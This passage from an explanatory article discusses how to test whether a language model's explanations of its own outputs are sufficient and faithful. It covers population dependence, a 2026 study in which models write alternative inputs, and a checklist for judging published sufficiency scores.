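These objections are a better reason to improve the controls than to give up the tests. In their own guidelines, Herrewijnen and colleagues ask testers to account for randomness, sensitivity to prompts and artificial inputs, and testers can at least partly measure all three. They would like researchers to pay more attention to whether explanations help people make decisions. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a way to test faithfulness.

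### Enough information for which inputs?

Even a well-controlled sufficiency test can give different results for the same model and explanation, depending on the population it uses. Suppose a model recommends a retirement specialist only to clients who are over 60 and want to plan for retirement, and it explains one recommendation by saying that the client is 64. The client's age is enough to determine the recommendation at a bank where all the clients over 60 want to plan for retirement, but not at a bank where half of them want to buy a home instead.

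*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) proves a general version of this. If inputs that fit an explanation can lead to different outputs, the explanation can be sufficient for one distribution of inputs and insufficient for another. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless researchers report which alternative inputs they considered.

The sufficiency drop uses only one altered input, which contains just the chosen passage, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) sets out formally. For the film review, that input is "wonderful clever", which hardly resembles a real review. Keeping those two words and varying the rest could give a different result.

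Nguyen and colleagues have a model answer a question, explain its answer, and then write other inputs that could have the same explanation. The model answers those too, and the researchers compare the new answers with the original one. This ought to favor the model, since it writes the inputs itself, but the explanations were still generally insufficient. The scores were only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy.

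Nguyen and colleagues could also predict the highest and lowest scores from the model's internal state at the final token. That state therefore contains some information about whether an explanation is sufficient, but this result doesn't show that the model uses the information when it explains itself.

### A checklist for published scores

- **Fresh session:** Did the model classify the changed input in a new conversation? If not, it may have copied the expected answer.
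- **Denominator:** How many inputs did the researchers start with, and how many did they discard for wrong answers, refusals or unusable explanations?
- **Control:** How often did the answer change when the input stayed the same, or when the researchers masked other words? For claims about self-knowledge, how well did another model's explanations do?
- **Amount removed:** How much of the text did the explanation mask or rewrite? A model can pass by blanking out nearly everything or by making a needlessly large edit.
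- **Wording variants:** How many versions of the prompt did the researchers try, and what was the lowest score?
- **Interval:** How precise is the score? If 45 of 60 explanations pass, the rate is 75%, but its 95% interval runs from about 64% to 86%.
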